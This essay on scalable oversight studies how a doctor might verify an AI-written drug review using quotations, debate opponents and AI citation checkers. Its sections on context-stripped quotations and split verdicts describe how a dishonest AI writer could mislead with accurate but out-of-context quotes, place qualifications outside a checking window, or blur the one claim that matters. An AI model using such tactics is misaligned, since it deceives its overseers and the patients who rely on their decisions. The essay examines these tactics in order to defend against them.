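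The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of the pairs, and almost all the models were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best on general tests of AI agents. Because there were only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

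The test didn't involve debate, so its results don't show whether an opponent would help. But Baig and colleagues found that some disagreements in discussions among researchers arose because one of them had misread a proposal, and pointing to the right sentence would fix that. Others were about how well a technique would work, which no sentence in the proposal could settle.

### Whether success carries over

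A method that closes an information gap may not help with a skill gap. Once a debater finds the sentence about liver damage, the doctor can usually understand it as well as the AI can. But a judge who can't follow a logical argument needs an explanation, and must then be able to follow that explanation.

There is still some reason to expect success to carry over. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the logic puzzles by itself, while the model it judged could solve 62.5%, and a critic improved its verdicts considerably. The judge didn't need to solve a puzzle to notice that an answer broke a rule. In the programming example, the impossible request was a short proof that the program was wrong, just as a passage can disprove the claim that "no report mentions liver damage".

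This suggests that the important difference is whether an error can be shown with short evidence that the judge can understand. Many errors about sources can be shown this way, and so can some errors in reasoning. The flaws in a bad research proposal often can't, at least until somebody carries out the research.

The review's claim that the drug's effect fades with time falls between a source question and a reasoning question. If the longer trials enrolled sicker patients, a critic could cite the tables that show it, and the doctor could confirm this in a few minutes. But citing more tables might not help the doctor decide whether this difference explains the smaller benefits.

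## Accurate quotations that mislead

A critic that quotes a table or a sentence helps the doctor only if the passage means in the report what it seems to mean on its own. The argument for pointers depends on this in its third premise, which is that a passage read with a little surrounding text shows what the source says.

A context-stripped quotation is a word-for-word quotation that misleads because the writer left out the surrounding text. Every quotation leaves something out, so Fallacy Files' *Quoting Out of Context* counts a quotation as out of context only if the omission changes its meaning. It adds that the shorter a passage is, the more its meaning depends on context. This is a problem for pointers, which take little effort to check because the passages are short.

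Communication researchers call the practice contextomy. Song, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Contextomized Quotes in News Headlines by Contrastive Learning*, cite Matthew McGlone's description of it as a "common spin tactic" among reporters with a political agenda. It takes several forms:

| How the quotation misleads | Words quoted | What the quoter left out |
|---|---|---|
| Drops a qualification | "a fantastic movie" | "as long as you aren't looking for plot or character development" |
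| Presents a view the speaker rejects as the speaker's own | "there is no proven link between smoking and lung cancer" | Al Gore was describing what some tobacco company scientists claim |
| Presents a quiz option as a fact | "Right to property is legal right but not a Fundamental Right" | The page asks which of two statements is correct |
| Moves a finding to other people or another date | "most patients returned to work within a month" | Every patient was under 40, and the claim is about patients over 65 |
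| Takes irony literally | "the best play I've seen all year" | The reviewer had seen no other play that year |

The finding about returning to work is invented. The quiz comes from the cited answers that Worledge and colleagues tested, and the other three examples come from Walton and Macagno's *Wrenching from Context* (2009). The two reviews are made up, but the Gore case is real. During the 1996 US presidential campaign, a Republican press aide accurately quoted those words from a 1992 television interview. Gore had gone on to say in the interview that smoking does cause lung cancer. Walton and Macagno argue that the quoter attributes to someone a commitment that the person never made.

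Sometimes the missing context is the occasion on which the words were spoken rather than a neighbouring sentence. In 1989, Representative Claudine Schneider told a gathering of Republicans that Vice-President Dan Quayle, after touring Latin America, regretted not having studied Latin harder. She then admitted that the story was a joke, but several publications reported it as true.

### How often it happens without intent

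Three of the 1,383 citations in Worledge and colleagues' quoted answers failed, and all three were taken out of context. The quiz option was one of them. The quiz statement happens to be correct, because India removed property from its list of fundamental rights in 1978. But a false option would have looked just as convincing when quoted, so the quotation gave the reader no reason to believe this one.

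This problem occurred in 1 of 998 citations for the free rewordings that added nothing, and in 5 of 193 for GPT-4 with citations added afterwards, about twelve times the rate for quotations. These counts are tiny, but the difference makes sense, because a tool that searches for text resembling a finished claim can easily pick a sentence whose context contradicts it. A dishonest writer, who also starts from the conclusion, would look for such sentences on purpose.

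The study may also have missed some cases, because the source material for most of the systems came in extracts of about 1,000 characters, or roughly 170 words. If a decisive qualification was elsewhere on the page, the annotators would probably not have seen it.

Joining quotations together creates further problems. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) had people examine 1,600 summaries of news articles, all made by copying sentences or parts of sentences from the source. The annotators found at least one problem in 30.3% of them. Most often, it was no longer clear what a word such as "he" or "that" referred to, or a "but" appeared without the sentence it contrasted with. These faults mostly confuse readers rather than deceive them. In 3.9% of the summaries, though, a word referred to the wrong thing, and 4.9% misled readers in some way that involved neither unclear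 references nor broken connections between sentences.

One summary of an article about Mount Everest placed "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", although the climbers had died trying to climb the mountain. Both fragments are quoted exactly, so each would pass a separate check against the article. Of the 16 systems that Zhang and colleagues compared, the one that caused the fewest problems copied the first three sentences of the article, which is a point in favour of quoting one unbroken passage instead of assembling pieces.

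### Why a dishonest writer would choose it

Exact matching catches changes to the wording. Walton and Macagno cite the radio host Rush Limbaugh, who claimed that President Obama had told people not to expect house prices to rise by 10 or 20 percent "over our lifetimes ever again". Obama had said they should not assume rises of 20, 30 or 40 percent every year. A program with a transcript of the speech could have flagged the difference, but it would have passed the quotation from Gore.

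Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, list "real citations used out of context" among the ways language models mislead people. They argue that technically true but misleading statements evade simple fact-checking, so a model that deceives people strategically may prefer them. All 50 benchmarks they surveyed tested for made-up content, but only three touched on misleading uses of true statements, and none focused mainly on them. Developers who rely on these benchmarks could therefore train away invented quotations without noticing an increase in misleading ones.

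A label that marks the quotation as "verified" may make readers less careful. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, an experiment with a commercial chatbot, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found that people trusted answers more when they came with citations, even random ones. Participants trusted answers less when they checked the citations, although people who already had doubts may have checked more often. The experiment did not test a "verified" label, so the label's effect is a guess. But checking is less likely to expose a quotation taken out of context than a random citation, because the quoted words do appear in the source.

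### True passages about something else

Moving a finding to another date or population is the easiest form to test, because researchers can change one detail and leave the rest alone. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) did this with 959 multiple-choice questions in *MisleadQA*. Some ask for a state's minimum wage on a particular date. The model might see a passage with the right answer, a true passage about a different date, or a false passage that assigns the other date's wage to the date in the question. The last two point to the same wrong answer.

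Wang and colleagues counted only questions that a model had answered correctly with no passage at all. The table gives the share of these on which six open models then chose the wrong answer that the passage pointed to:

| Misleading passage | Shown alone | Shown with the right passage |
|---|---|---|
| True, but about another person or thing, place or date | 29.3% | 0.9% |
| False | 75.4% | 21.0% |

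One model, OLMo-2-13B, chose the wrong answer 72.8% of the time, which raised the average to 29.3%. The other five averaged 20.6%. All six were small by current standards and answered without reasoning first, so stronger models would probably do better.

However, the test made the task easier for the models, which could already answer the questions correctly. Each true passage also stated which date, place or person it was about. A dishonest writer would leave the date out of the quotation. The passage would then appear to be about the right year, making it more like the test's false passages than its true ones.

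The 0.9% is encouraging because it suggests that missing context does little harm once someone supplies it. The researchers supplied it in the experiment, but a doctor with 40 reports needs another way to get it.

### A definition forty pages away

Suppose trial 12 has a 100-page full study report. The AI's review accurately quotes a sentence from page 8: "pain scores fell by 1.4 points in the treated group". Page 48 defines "treated group" as the patients who took the drug for all 12 weeks. Only 80 of the 140 patients who started the drug did so.

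If the 60 who stopped early did not improve at all, the average fall among everyone who started was 80 × 1.4 ÷ 140, or 0.8 points. The doctor needs the average for everyone who starts the drug, because some patients will stop taking it. The quotation is exact and consistent with everything on page 8, but it makes the drug look almost twice as effective as it was for the patients who started it.

The software could display a fixed amount of text around every quotation. Displaying 240 words would expose the misleading quotations from Gore, the quiz option and both reviews, because in each case the correction is in the same sentence or the next few. Doubling that to 480 words would cut the number of claims the doctor can check in an hour from about 55 to 29.

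Both windows end well before page 48. A window that extended 40 pages in both directions would cover pages 1 to 48, or 14,400 words, and the doctor would spend the whole hour on one claim. A dishonest writer who knew the window's size could also look for quotations whose qualifications fall just outside it. It would probably be better to choose what to show based on the document's structure, for example by displaying a table's heading or a term's definition along with the quotation. But the software would have to recognize "treated group" as a defined term, and many documents don't define their terms so clearly.

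A second AI, acting as an opponent, could read the study report and quote the missing definition on page 48, along with the number of patients who stopped. The doctor spends a minute or two on this, and only for claims the opponent disputes. The opponent has to read 30,000 words, which is little work for an AI.

How the opponent presents the correction may matter. When Wang and colleagues showed models a false passage followed by the right one, the models chose the wrong answer 38.1% of the time, compared with 3.9% when the right passage came first. When the false passage was replaced with a true one about something else, the order hardly mattered. An opponent normally speaks second, so just offering a different figure would be risky, because it would leave the doctor with two that seem to conflict. The opponent should show that the first figure covers only the patients who finished.

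People may also hold on to the first impression. Pacific Standard's *The Danger of Impartial Reporting* (2016) describes experiments at Kent State University in which participants read about a theft from a home. One version accused the homeowner's son, while another left readers to draw their own conclusions. According to the magazine, people hold more firmly to conclusions they reach themselves, even when they are wrong. A quotation stripped of its context can lead readers to this kind of conclusion, since the writer never has to state the false claim.

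An opponent can't quote context that the corpus doesn't contain. If the only record of Schneider's speech were a newspaper article that reported the joke as fact, nothing in it would reveal the mistake. Similarly, an opponent couldn't quote a correction to trial 12 if the journal had published it separately and nobody had added it to the 40 reports.

Readers may also disagree about what the restored context shows. Gore said in 1999 that in Congress he "took the initiative in creating the Internet", and opponents turned this into a claim to have invented it. Walton and Macagno argue that the surrounding text shows Gore was talking about promoting projects. Another reader could still think Gore claimed too much credit.

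A dishonest opponent could misuse the right to add context by attaching a true but unimportant caveat to a sound quotation. True but irrelevant facts similarly misled judges in some of the debates. The writer therefore needs a chance to reply, which gives the doctor more to read.

Another AI could compare each quotation with the full report and flag the ones that mislead. The doctor would read only the flagged quotations, so this remedy might take the least of the doctor's time. But it depends more than the others on a model's ability to notice what is missing, and the evidence on that ability is old or comes from small models.

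Song and colleagues trained detectors to find misleading quotations in Korean news headlines. One headline quoted an expert as warning that a debt crisis like Greece's was on the horizon, but in the article the expert said only that this might happen if the country neglected its finances. The best detector had an F1 score of 0.77, where 1 would mean finding every misleading quotation with no false flags. Two trained annotators agreed almost perfectly on which quotations were misleading, so people could make the distinction consistently.

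But the researchers left out every headline quotation that appeared word for word in the article, reasoning that string matching could detect those without any training. String matching can't detect that the writer has dropped the "if" before the quoted words, so the study didn't test the kind of misleading quotation that matters most here.

Zhang and colleagues found that four of the five automatic measures they tried had little or no correlation with people's judgements of the copied summaries. The models in Wang and colleagues' experiment identified only 62.4% of the true but inapplicable passages when asked directly whether they applied. When a model answered the questions separately, it still chose the wrong answer on 20.3% of those where it had identified the mismatch.

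Wang and colleagues told the models to use only passages that applied to the question and to decline to answer if none did. When the models were given a true but inapplicable passage, this instruction cut wrong answers of the kind the passage suggested from 29.3% to 15.1% and raised refusals from 12.2% to 77.9%. Refusing was correct under the instruction, since no applicable passage was available, but the models also gave fewer correct answers when they had the right passage. A checker with similar instructions might give the doctor too many warnings about sound quotations.

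In the example, the checker would have to connect a phrase on page 8 with a definition on page 48 that never mentions pain. A current model that reads all 100 pages might well do this, but a system that retrieves only the passages most similar to the quotation could easily miss the definition. The checker should also show the passage each warning is based on.

**Making the writer quote the strongest contrary passage.** The writer would have to follow each quotation in the review with the passage from the same source that counts most against the impression the quotation gives. This is a useful discipline for an honest writer, and page 48 would be an obvious choice. A second passage of 240 words for every claim would give the doctor as much to read as the 480-word window.

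A dishonest writer could technically follow the rule by quoting a sentence about mild headaches. The doctor couldn't tell that this was a weak choice without knowing about page 48. A writer could also say that the report contains no contrary passage, and the doctor would have to read all 100 pages to confirm that.

The rule is more useful with an opponent. If the opponent finds page 48, the doctor can compare it with the sentence about headaches in a couple of minutes and see which matters more. The writer also can't excuse the omission by saying that nobody asked for the definition. The hospital might then reject the whole review rather than correct one sentence, which would make the trick riskier for a writer that expects an opponent to look. But rejection would harshly penalize an honest writer that had overlooked the page, and the doctor couldn't easily tell a mistake from a deliberate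 omission.

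## When judges disagree whether a passage supports a claim

Once an opponent has shown the doctor page 48, the doctor has all the relevant text but still has to decide whether the report supports the review's sentence. Every method described so far ends with a judgement like this, and the fourth premise of the argument for pointers is that careful readers will agree about it. Nakano and colleagues assumed something similar when they had raters judge answers against references, but they didn't measure agreement. Later researchers did, and often found that it was only moderate.

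### Why careful readers disagree

Judges sometimes disagree because the claim's wording has two meanings. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a summary in which Angela Merkel speaks "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". This could mean that Trump commented on both subjects, or that Merkel spoke after his climate comments and after Brexit. The source article supports only the second reading.

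Readers also have different background knowledge. One article says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963 and collected his sixth in 1986. A summary says that he won the Masters Tournament six times. A golf fan will find the summary fully supported, because the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket, but someone who doesn't follow golf will find nothing about the Masters in the passage.

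Two readers who understand a text the same way may still have different standards of support. Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, discuss a sentence about an organization that hopes to add 25 or 35 people once its new building opens. Readers disagree about whether this sentence supports the claim that there is already a waiting list. Some infer that there must be one, while others accept only what the sentence states.

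Researchers have argued for two decades about the right standard for deciding whether a passage supports a claim. In formal logic, a passage entails a claim if the claim is true in every possible situation where the passage is true. Language model researchers mostly use a looser test, whether a typical reader would infer from the passage that the claim is most likely true. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) recount that Zaenen and colleagues wanted precise rules about how much world knowledge a reader may use, and that Manning replied that the task should feel natural to untrained people.

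Judges who can answer only "yes" or "no" have no good answer when a passage partly supports a claim. For example, a reviewer might write that a method beats all its rivals when the paper shows that it beats most of them.

Some readers also make mistakes. Another summary of the golf article says Camilo Villegas tied a record by scoring two holes-in-one. The record was for five holes-in-one by all the players that day. Of the four people who labelled this sentence for an earlier dataset, two called it "questionable" and one called it harmless.

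More raters would average out the mistakes, but not the other differences. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski asked 50 people to rate each of about 500 pairs of sentences. The ratings gathered around one value for many pairs, but for others they formed separate clusters that also appeared in held-back ratings. The disagreements persisted when the researchers varied how much context the raters saw.

Agreement among judges can also hide an ambiguity. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) describes a case where 82 of 100 people took technological advancement to imply advancement in electronics, although plenty of technology isn't electronic.

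### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure is the share of cases in which two judges give the same verdict. This can look impressive for a bad reason, since two judges who approve nearly everything will agree nearly always. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected from chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure that works for any number of judges, even if some skipped items. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance.

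*SimInter*, a 2026 project on simulated film viewers, shows how far the measures can diverge. Three graduate students judged 105 claims about viewers' tastes against interview transcripts. The first accepted 98 claims as at least partly supported, and the second accepted 103. These two gave the same verdict on 98 claims, or 93.3%.

If each had accepted that many claims at random, they would have agreed on (98/105 × 103/105) + (7/105 × 2/105), or 91.7%, of them. Kappa is therefore 0.0165 / 0.0832, or 0.20. The low value is partly an artefact of how few claims they rejected. But a supervisor cares most about the rejections, and the two annotators both rejected only one of the eight claims that either rejected.

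The three annotators also applied different standards for full support. The most lenient marked 68.6% of the claims as fully supported, and the strictest marked only 24.8%. The strictest apparently required nearly the same words to appear in the transcript, while the others accepted paraphrase. The instructions hadn't specified how much explicit evidence was enough, and the annotators had no practice round.

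### The gray zone

Ordinary AI summaries contain many sentences of this kind. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, labelled 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries, most of them news, written by GPT-5 and other models. They gave the doubtful cases their own categories:

| Category | Share of sentences |
|---|---|
| The document states it, perhaps in other words | 61% |
| The document implies it | 13% |
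| It follows from the document plus outside knowledge | 9% |
| It has readings that would get different labels | under 1% |
| The document contradicts it, or nothing supports it | 15% |

The sentence about Nicklaus and the Masters belongs in the third row, which the researchers call "Out-Dependent". To use this label, an annotator had to cite a reliable web page that supplied the missing fact. The citation records what the reader needs to know, so this method improves on asking what an ordinary hearer would accept, as Rashkin and colleagues did.

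Judges can still disagree about where the meaning of the words ends and outside knowledge begins. Ding and colleagues count the meanings of words as part of the document, but what a phrase means can depend on the reader. For a golfer, "wearing the green jacket" practically means winning the Masters. A doctor will read "raised transaminases" as a statement about the liver, while a hospital accountant may need a reference to make that connection.

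Koupaee and colleagues found far more ambiguity in summaries of public meetings. Professional linguists marked 131 of 770 sentences (17%) as open to readings that would lead to opposite verdicts. The rate was higher partly because their list of 16 types of ambiguity included unstated inferences and missing context. Only 29% of the ambiguous sentences, or about 5% of all sentences, were ambiguous in meaning. Agreement on whether a sentence was ambiguous was also limited, with a kappa of about 0.73.

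So neither 1% nor 17% is a general rate of ambiguity that would apply to a drug review. Still, both studies suggest that borderline cases are too common to ignore. If the rate were 9%, a review with 200 claims would contain 18 whose support depends on what the reader already knows.

### Verdicts on a whole text

A doctor short of time might prefer one verdict on the whole review. In principle a text is faithful only if every sentence is, but people who give a single verdict may not apply that rule. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested this in *Averaging Bias*, using four collections of summaries in which each summary had one label. They had five small and medium-sized AI models judge every sentence separately, then compared each summary's label with the average and the lowest of its sentence verdicts.

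If a summary has three sentences and one is wrong, the average sentence score is 0.67 and the lowest is 0. The labels correlated better with the average than with the lowest score for all five models in two of the collections, and for three of the five in the other two.

One of the two clear results, from HaluEval, is weaker than it looks because Ding and colleagues list ChatGPT, not people, as that collection's annotator. In the other, from AggreFact-Other, the differences between the correlations are small compared with their margins of error. The five models also judged the same summaries, so their results aren't five independent tests.

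The manual review is more convincing. In AggreFact-Other, all five models flagged a sentence in 40% of the summaries labelled faithful. An annotator checked a sample of 28 flagged sentences and found that 22 were unfaithful. People do approve texts that contain errors, either because they judge the text's overall quality or because they miss the errors. Either way, a supervisor should ask for a verdict on each important claim.

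### Are objective claims easier to settle?

Judges may disagree about objective claims as often as about subjective ones. In *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026), two AI models labelled 800 claims from reviews of machine-learning papers, such as the complaint that a paper lacks a particular experiment. They labelled each claim as supported, partially supported, not supported or impossible to determine, and a person decided when they disagreed. The models disagreed on 184 of 444 objective claims (41.4%) and 136 of 356 subjective ones (38.2%).

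Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues suggest that an objective claim can depend on one fact somewhere in a long paper, and that the two models may find different passages. But for these labels the models read the authors' replies to the reviewers, not the papers. A gap this large would also arise by chance about a third of the time. The result gives no good reason to think objective claims are harder, but it counts against the assumption that they are easy.

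The researchers also labelled the same claims a second time using only the papers, and the two sets of labels matched on 175 of the 800 claims (21.9%). Given how often each label occurred, chance would produce 20.4% agreement, so kappa is about 0.02. The labels can differ when an author concedes a criticism that the paper neither confirms nor refutes. Here the choice of source mattered more than the choice of judge, so a claim needs to specify which document it is about.

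People did much better than the models. Two trained annotators labelled 300 of the claims using detailed guidelines with examples, and reached a kappa of about 0.96. Of the 29 differences between their labels and the benchmark's own, 20 involved the label "partially supported" and only three were reversals between supported and not supported.

### What a dishonest writer can do with a split verdict

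A random borderline claim will often be harmless, but a dishonest writer can choose which claim is borderline. If the hospital's decision depends on liver safety, the writer can make the sentence about liver safety vague and keep the other 199 exact. The debate may then be about whether raised enzymes count as liver damage, with neither side misquoting anything.

The result of that debate depends on who the judge is. If half of doctors count raised enzymes as liver damage, the same arguments will win before some doctors and lose before others. Doubly-efficient debate has the AI predict how opinion will split, but this helps little here because the whole claim can depend on one disputed report.

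Borderline claims also take longer to check. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) needed about four minutes on average for each difficult case they examined in *Verifying the Verifiers*. If 9% of the review's claims took that long, the doctor could check about 44 claims in an hour instead of 55.

The same study shows how disputed labels limit what anyone can learn about an AI checker. Seo and colleagues collected 1,749 examples from 14 tests of whether a document supports a statement. They then examined 344 where at least one AI model had contradicted the human label with reasoning that other models found sound:

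| What the researchers decided | Examples | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|
| The case was ambiguous | 159 | 9.1% |
| The human label was wrong | 117 | 6.7% |
| The AI model was wrong | 68 | 3.9% |

The true rate of ambiguity is probably higher, because the researchers had already discarded about 42% of the original examples, those whose statement an AI judged ambiguous or unverifiable by itself. Even after this filtering, a perfect checker that matched the labels on half of the ambiguous cases would score only about 89% on this set.

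After the researchers corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 76 to 86 out of 100, and a small specialized checker fell from second place to fifth. Part of the rise may be circular, because AI models had chosen which labels to re-examine, and models tend to share opinions. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports that combining the ratings of people who disagree often makes AI judges appear to match or surpass humans. The study looked at descriptions of computer code, but combining disputed support labels could mislead in the same way.

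### Ways to reduce the damage

The hospital could set a written standard in advance, such as counting enzymes above three times the normal limit as liver damage. Peerify's human annotators agreed almost perfectly, which suggests that guidelines and examples help, although the claims they judged may also have been easier than SimInter's. Trained people don't always agree that well: *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) reports kappas of 0.76 and 0.63 for two small samples of deliberately distorted citations.

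A standard can produce agreement without being good. If judges accepted only nearly identical wording, they would seldom disagree, but they would reject many accurate paraphrases. Jayaweera and Dorr also point out that clarifying the instructions can fix gaps in them but can't make an ambiguous sentence unambiguous.

An "unclear" verdict spares judges from having to guess. The guidelines in *Where did you get that?* (2025) let annotators choose full, partial or no support, or say that they can't judge. But AI judges don't use such options reliably.

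Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave AI judges 150 claims for which a dataset listed the evidence as conflicting. The judges could answer "conflicting" and were instructed not to pick a side in such cases. A panel of three still picked a side for 18.7% of the claims, and four newer models did so for 21.3% to 48.0%. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification for lung patients who wear N-95 masks for a long time. The panel answered "refutes" with 96% confidence.

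When Xu later asked the judges only whether the evidence had two sides, two of them recognized the conflict in about two-thirds of the cases they had got wrong. Asking that question separately before asking for a verdict may therefore help. But nobody has independently confirmed the dataset's "conflicting" labels, so some of the judges' errors may be reasonable disagreements.

If judges disagree, the rules could require the writer to restate the claim until the judges agree. "No trial reports liver damage" might become "No trial reports liver failure, and trials 7 and 31 report raised enzymes." The doctor then learns about the raised enzymes, which the vague wording had hidden, and a dishonest writer can no longer exploit the ambiguity.

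Rewriting the claim is probably the best remedy when it concerns one or two passages, but repeated rewriting pushes the text towards quotation. "Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986" is safe, but it's less useful to someone who wants to know how many times he won the Masters. The writer could instead say that he won his sixth Masters that year and add a second pointer to a page that explains the jacket.

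Disagreement among judges can help the doctor decide where to look. Koupaee and colleagues had AI debaters argue that a summary was faithful or unfaithful, and had a model label it ambiguous if both sides had sound arguments. The method had a balanced accuracy of 71.4% at identifying the cases the linguists considered ambiguous, compared with 50% for guessing. It may work less well with stronger debaters, who could make almost any position look sound.

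A single AI judge isn't a good substitute for a person in settling these disputes. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), individual AI judges matched the human verdict on only 43% to 67% of the disputed cases about factual support.

The doctor could instead accept a claim only if several readers all accept it. Suppose each reader, deciding independently, accepts a borderline claim half the time. Three readers would all accept it only one time in eight. If each reader accepts good claims 95% of the time, requiring all three to agree would also reject about 14% of good claims. That seems acceptable if rejected claims are only rewritten or checked more closely.

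### Is judging reasoning any easier?

People also disagree about whether an inference follows. In *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) collected five annotations for each step in AI answers to complex questions. Annotators judged whether a Wikipedia paragraph supported each step that stated a fact, and whether each step that drew an inference followed from the earlier ones. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.49 for support and 0.46 for logic.

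This is the closest comparison available, and it shows almost no advantage for support judgements. The comparison is inexact because the annotators chose between four labels for support but only two for logic. Most of the inferences were also correct, which can lower alpha, just as rare rejections lowered kappa in SimInter.

The causes of disagreement differed more between support and logic judgements than the scores did. Among the support judgements with the least agreement, the most common problems were world knowledge and the definitions of the labels. For logic, they were calculations or units, and unclear references. Better instructions could settle many of the disputes about labels, and a calculator could settle many of the other disputes.

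Other comparisons give mixed results. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), annotators agreed 86.1% of the time on whether cited segments supported a claim. The researchers who compared research proposals for Baig and colleagues agreed less often, even when one proposal was clearly better. But in *EVIDENT* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate computer programs, people and AI judges rarely disagreed about whether an agent had completed its task, and disagreed more often about whether the evidence supported what the agent reported.

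So judging whether a passage supports a claim seems easier than judging the merit of research, about as hard as judging a single step of reasoning, and harder than checking an outcome that anyone can see. It is still the smaller problem for the doctor, mainly because the doctor can see the few words that caused a dispute and ask for a narrower claim without reconsidering the rest of the review. But if a disputed step is part of a long argument, a narrower version of it may no longer support the conclusion.

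## How well AI checkers judge citations

The doctor can settle a doubtful sentence by reading the passage it cites, but a long review cites more passages than anyone can read in an hour. An AI checker could check them all first and leave the doctor only the citations that look wrong. This is simpler than debate, because the checker only compares each claim with its cited passage and doesn't search the other reports for evidence against it.

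An automatic check has four steps:

1. Split the text into claims and match each one with its citation.
2. Fetch the cited source and find the relevant passage.
3. Judge whether the passage supports the claim.
4. Flag doubtful citations for a person to review.

Software can already do all of this. *RefVerifier* (2026) describes a tool that checks a scientific manuscript in a median of 11 minutes, with 71% agreement on its verdicts for real manuscripts.

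Mistakes in the first two steps can cause errors in the third. Zhang and Abernethy (2024), in *Detecting Reference Errors in Scientific Literature with Large Language Models*, describe how GPT-4 Turbo marked down a citation because the source didn't cover Greenland or Svalbard, although the writer had cited it only for data from South China. Fetching too little text also causes errors. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, warn that a checker that reads only the start of each passage can report several times as many unsupported citations as there really are.

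### Spotting an error and naming it

*How Are Citations Wrong?* tests eight models, including GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on VeriCite, a dataset of 1,453 citations built from research papers. Each citation pairs a sentence with the passage it cites. The models had to label each citation as correct or as one of nine kinds of error.

The table gives the range of F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, across the eight models with reasoning switched on.

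| Category | What the citing sentence does | Citations | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | Cites a passage that doesn't address the claim | 431 | 0.92–0.99 |
| Correct | Matches the passage | 504 | 0.78–0.86 |
| Numeric error | Gives 50% instead of 30% | 85 | 0.73–0.87 |
| Opposite | Turns an effect into no effect | 92 | 0.62–0.75 |
| Tortured phrase | Writes "device learning" for machine learning | 47 | 0.26–0.82 |
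| Entity error | Names the wrong disease or product | 116 | 0.39–0.55 |
| Over-generalization | Extends a finding about Twitter to all social media | 74 | 0.28–0.53 |
| Over-specific | Presents a general finding as a narrow one | 61 | 0.17–0.52 |
| Partial evidence | Adds cancer to a finding about heart disease and stroke | 25 | 0.19–0.43 |
| Other | Goes wrong in some other way | 18 | 0.00–0.06 |

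The models' macro-F1, the average F1 score over all ten categories, was 53.5 out of 100. It rose to 94.5 when the researchers counted only whether a model called the citation correct or incorrect. Without reasoning, the averages were 39.7 and 93.3, so reasoning mainly helped models tell similar errors apart.

The macro-F1 of 94.5 is probably too high. The researchers calculated it from the same answers by merging the nine kinds of error into one category, which can't change the F1 for correct citations. That F1 averaged about 82, so even a perfect score on incorrect citations would give a macro-F1, the average of the two, of only 91. The category scores imply a figure closer to 86. This is still far better than the near-chance performance of models that compared research proposals.

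The checkers made some of their mistakes by excusing errors they had noticed. According to one sentence, a new dataset had 300 more annotations than an older one, but the counts in the passage were 1,593 and 1,315. Claude Sonnet 5.5 calculated a difference of 278 and accepted 300 as "a reasonable approximation". Another model noticed "device learning" and dismissed it as "a minor typo". If the checkers had listed every discrepancy instead of deciding which ones mattered, the doctor would have seen both.

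VeriCite makes checking citations easier than it would be in practice. The models received the right passage, so they didn't have to find it in a paper. Researchers created most of the errors by altering correct citations, and 45% of the errors are in the easiest category, "no evidence". Most of the material also comes from machine learning, so the scores may not carry over to medicine.

### Errors that scientists really made

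AI checkers can perform much worse on citations from published articles than on short test claims. In *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to label citations as supported, contradicted or impossible to verify. Their best model reached a macro-F1 of 87.4 on SciFact, a collection of short scientific claims paired with abstracts. On 222 real citations from leading journals, the best of their trained language models reached 50.7, even when given sentences from the full papers. SciBERT, an older and simpler model, did slightly better at 53.2.

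Scores were lowest for contradicted citations, a group that also included citations with minor inaccuracies. The sample is small, some labels may be disputable, and newer models would probably do better. But the VeriCite results don't show how much better, because VeriCite tested them mostly on artificial errors.

Giving a checker the whole paper may not help. One model scored 35.1 when given the full text and 38.1 when given only the abstract and ten selected sentences. Before training, another model often accepted a claim just because the abstract was on the same topic. For example, it accepted the claim that 90% of sudden infant deaths occur before six months, although the abstract mentioned neither number.

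Human writers also make many citation errors. Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, pooled 28 studies and estimated that writers made some error in using 25.4% of the references in medical articles, and a serious error in using 11.9%, meaning that the source did not support the claim at all. A typical minor error was writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

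*Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025), by the same researchers, covers 46 studies and updates their estimates to 16.9% and 8.0%. The estimates are lower because the new analysis accounts for articles often citing the same reference more than once, not because writers became more careful. The original 28 studies gave 17.0% when recalculated this way.

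These figures measure how often human writers get citations wrong, not how often human checkers misjudge them. Judging by them, an AI review with 10% unsupported citations might be no worse than the medical literature it summarizes, but the doctor still needs to know which citations are wrong.

### Choosing a catch rate in advance

The share of citations judged unsupported can depend more on the checker's strictness than on the text being checked. Goo and colleagues ran five checkers on the same AI-written answers, and the checkers called between about 3% and about 18% of the citations unsupported. Much of the difference came from checkers rejecting citations that were in fact supported. On claims that humans had labeled, the strictest checker accepted only 25% of the supported claims. The most lenient accepted 90% of them but caught only 54% of the unsupported claims.

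Three of the checkers mostly agreed on which citations were sound, but one checker accepted 60% to 80% of the citations that another flagged. So a figure such as "5% of citations are unsupported" means little without the checker's name and settings.

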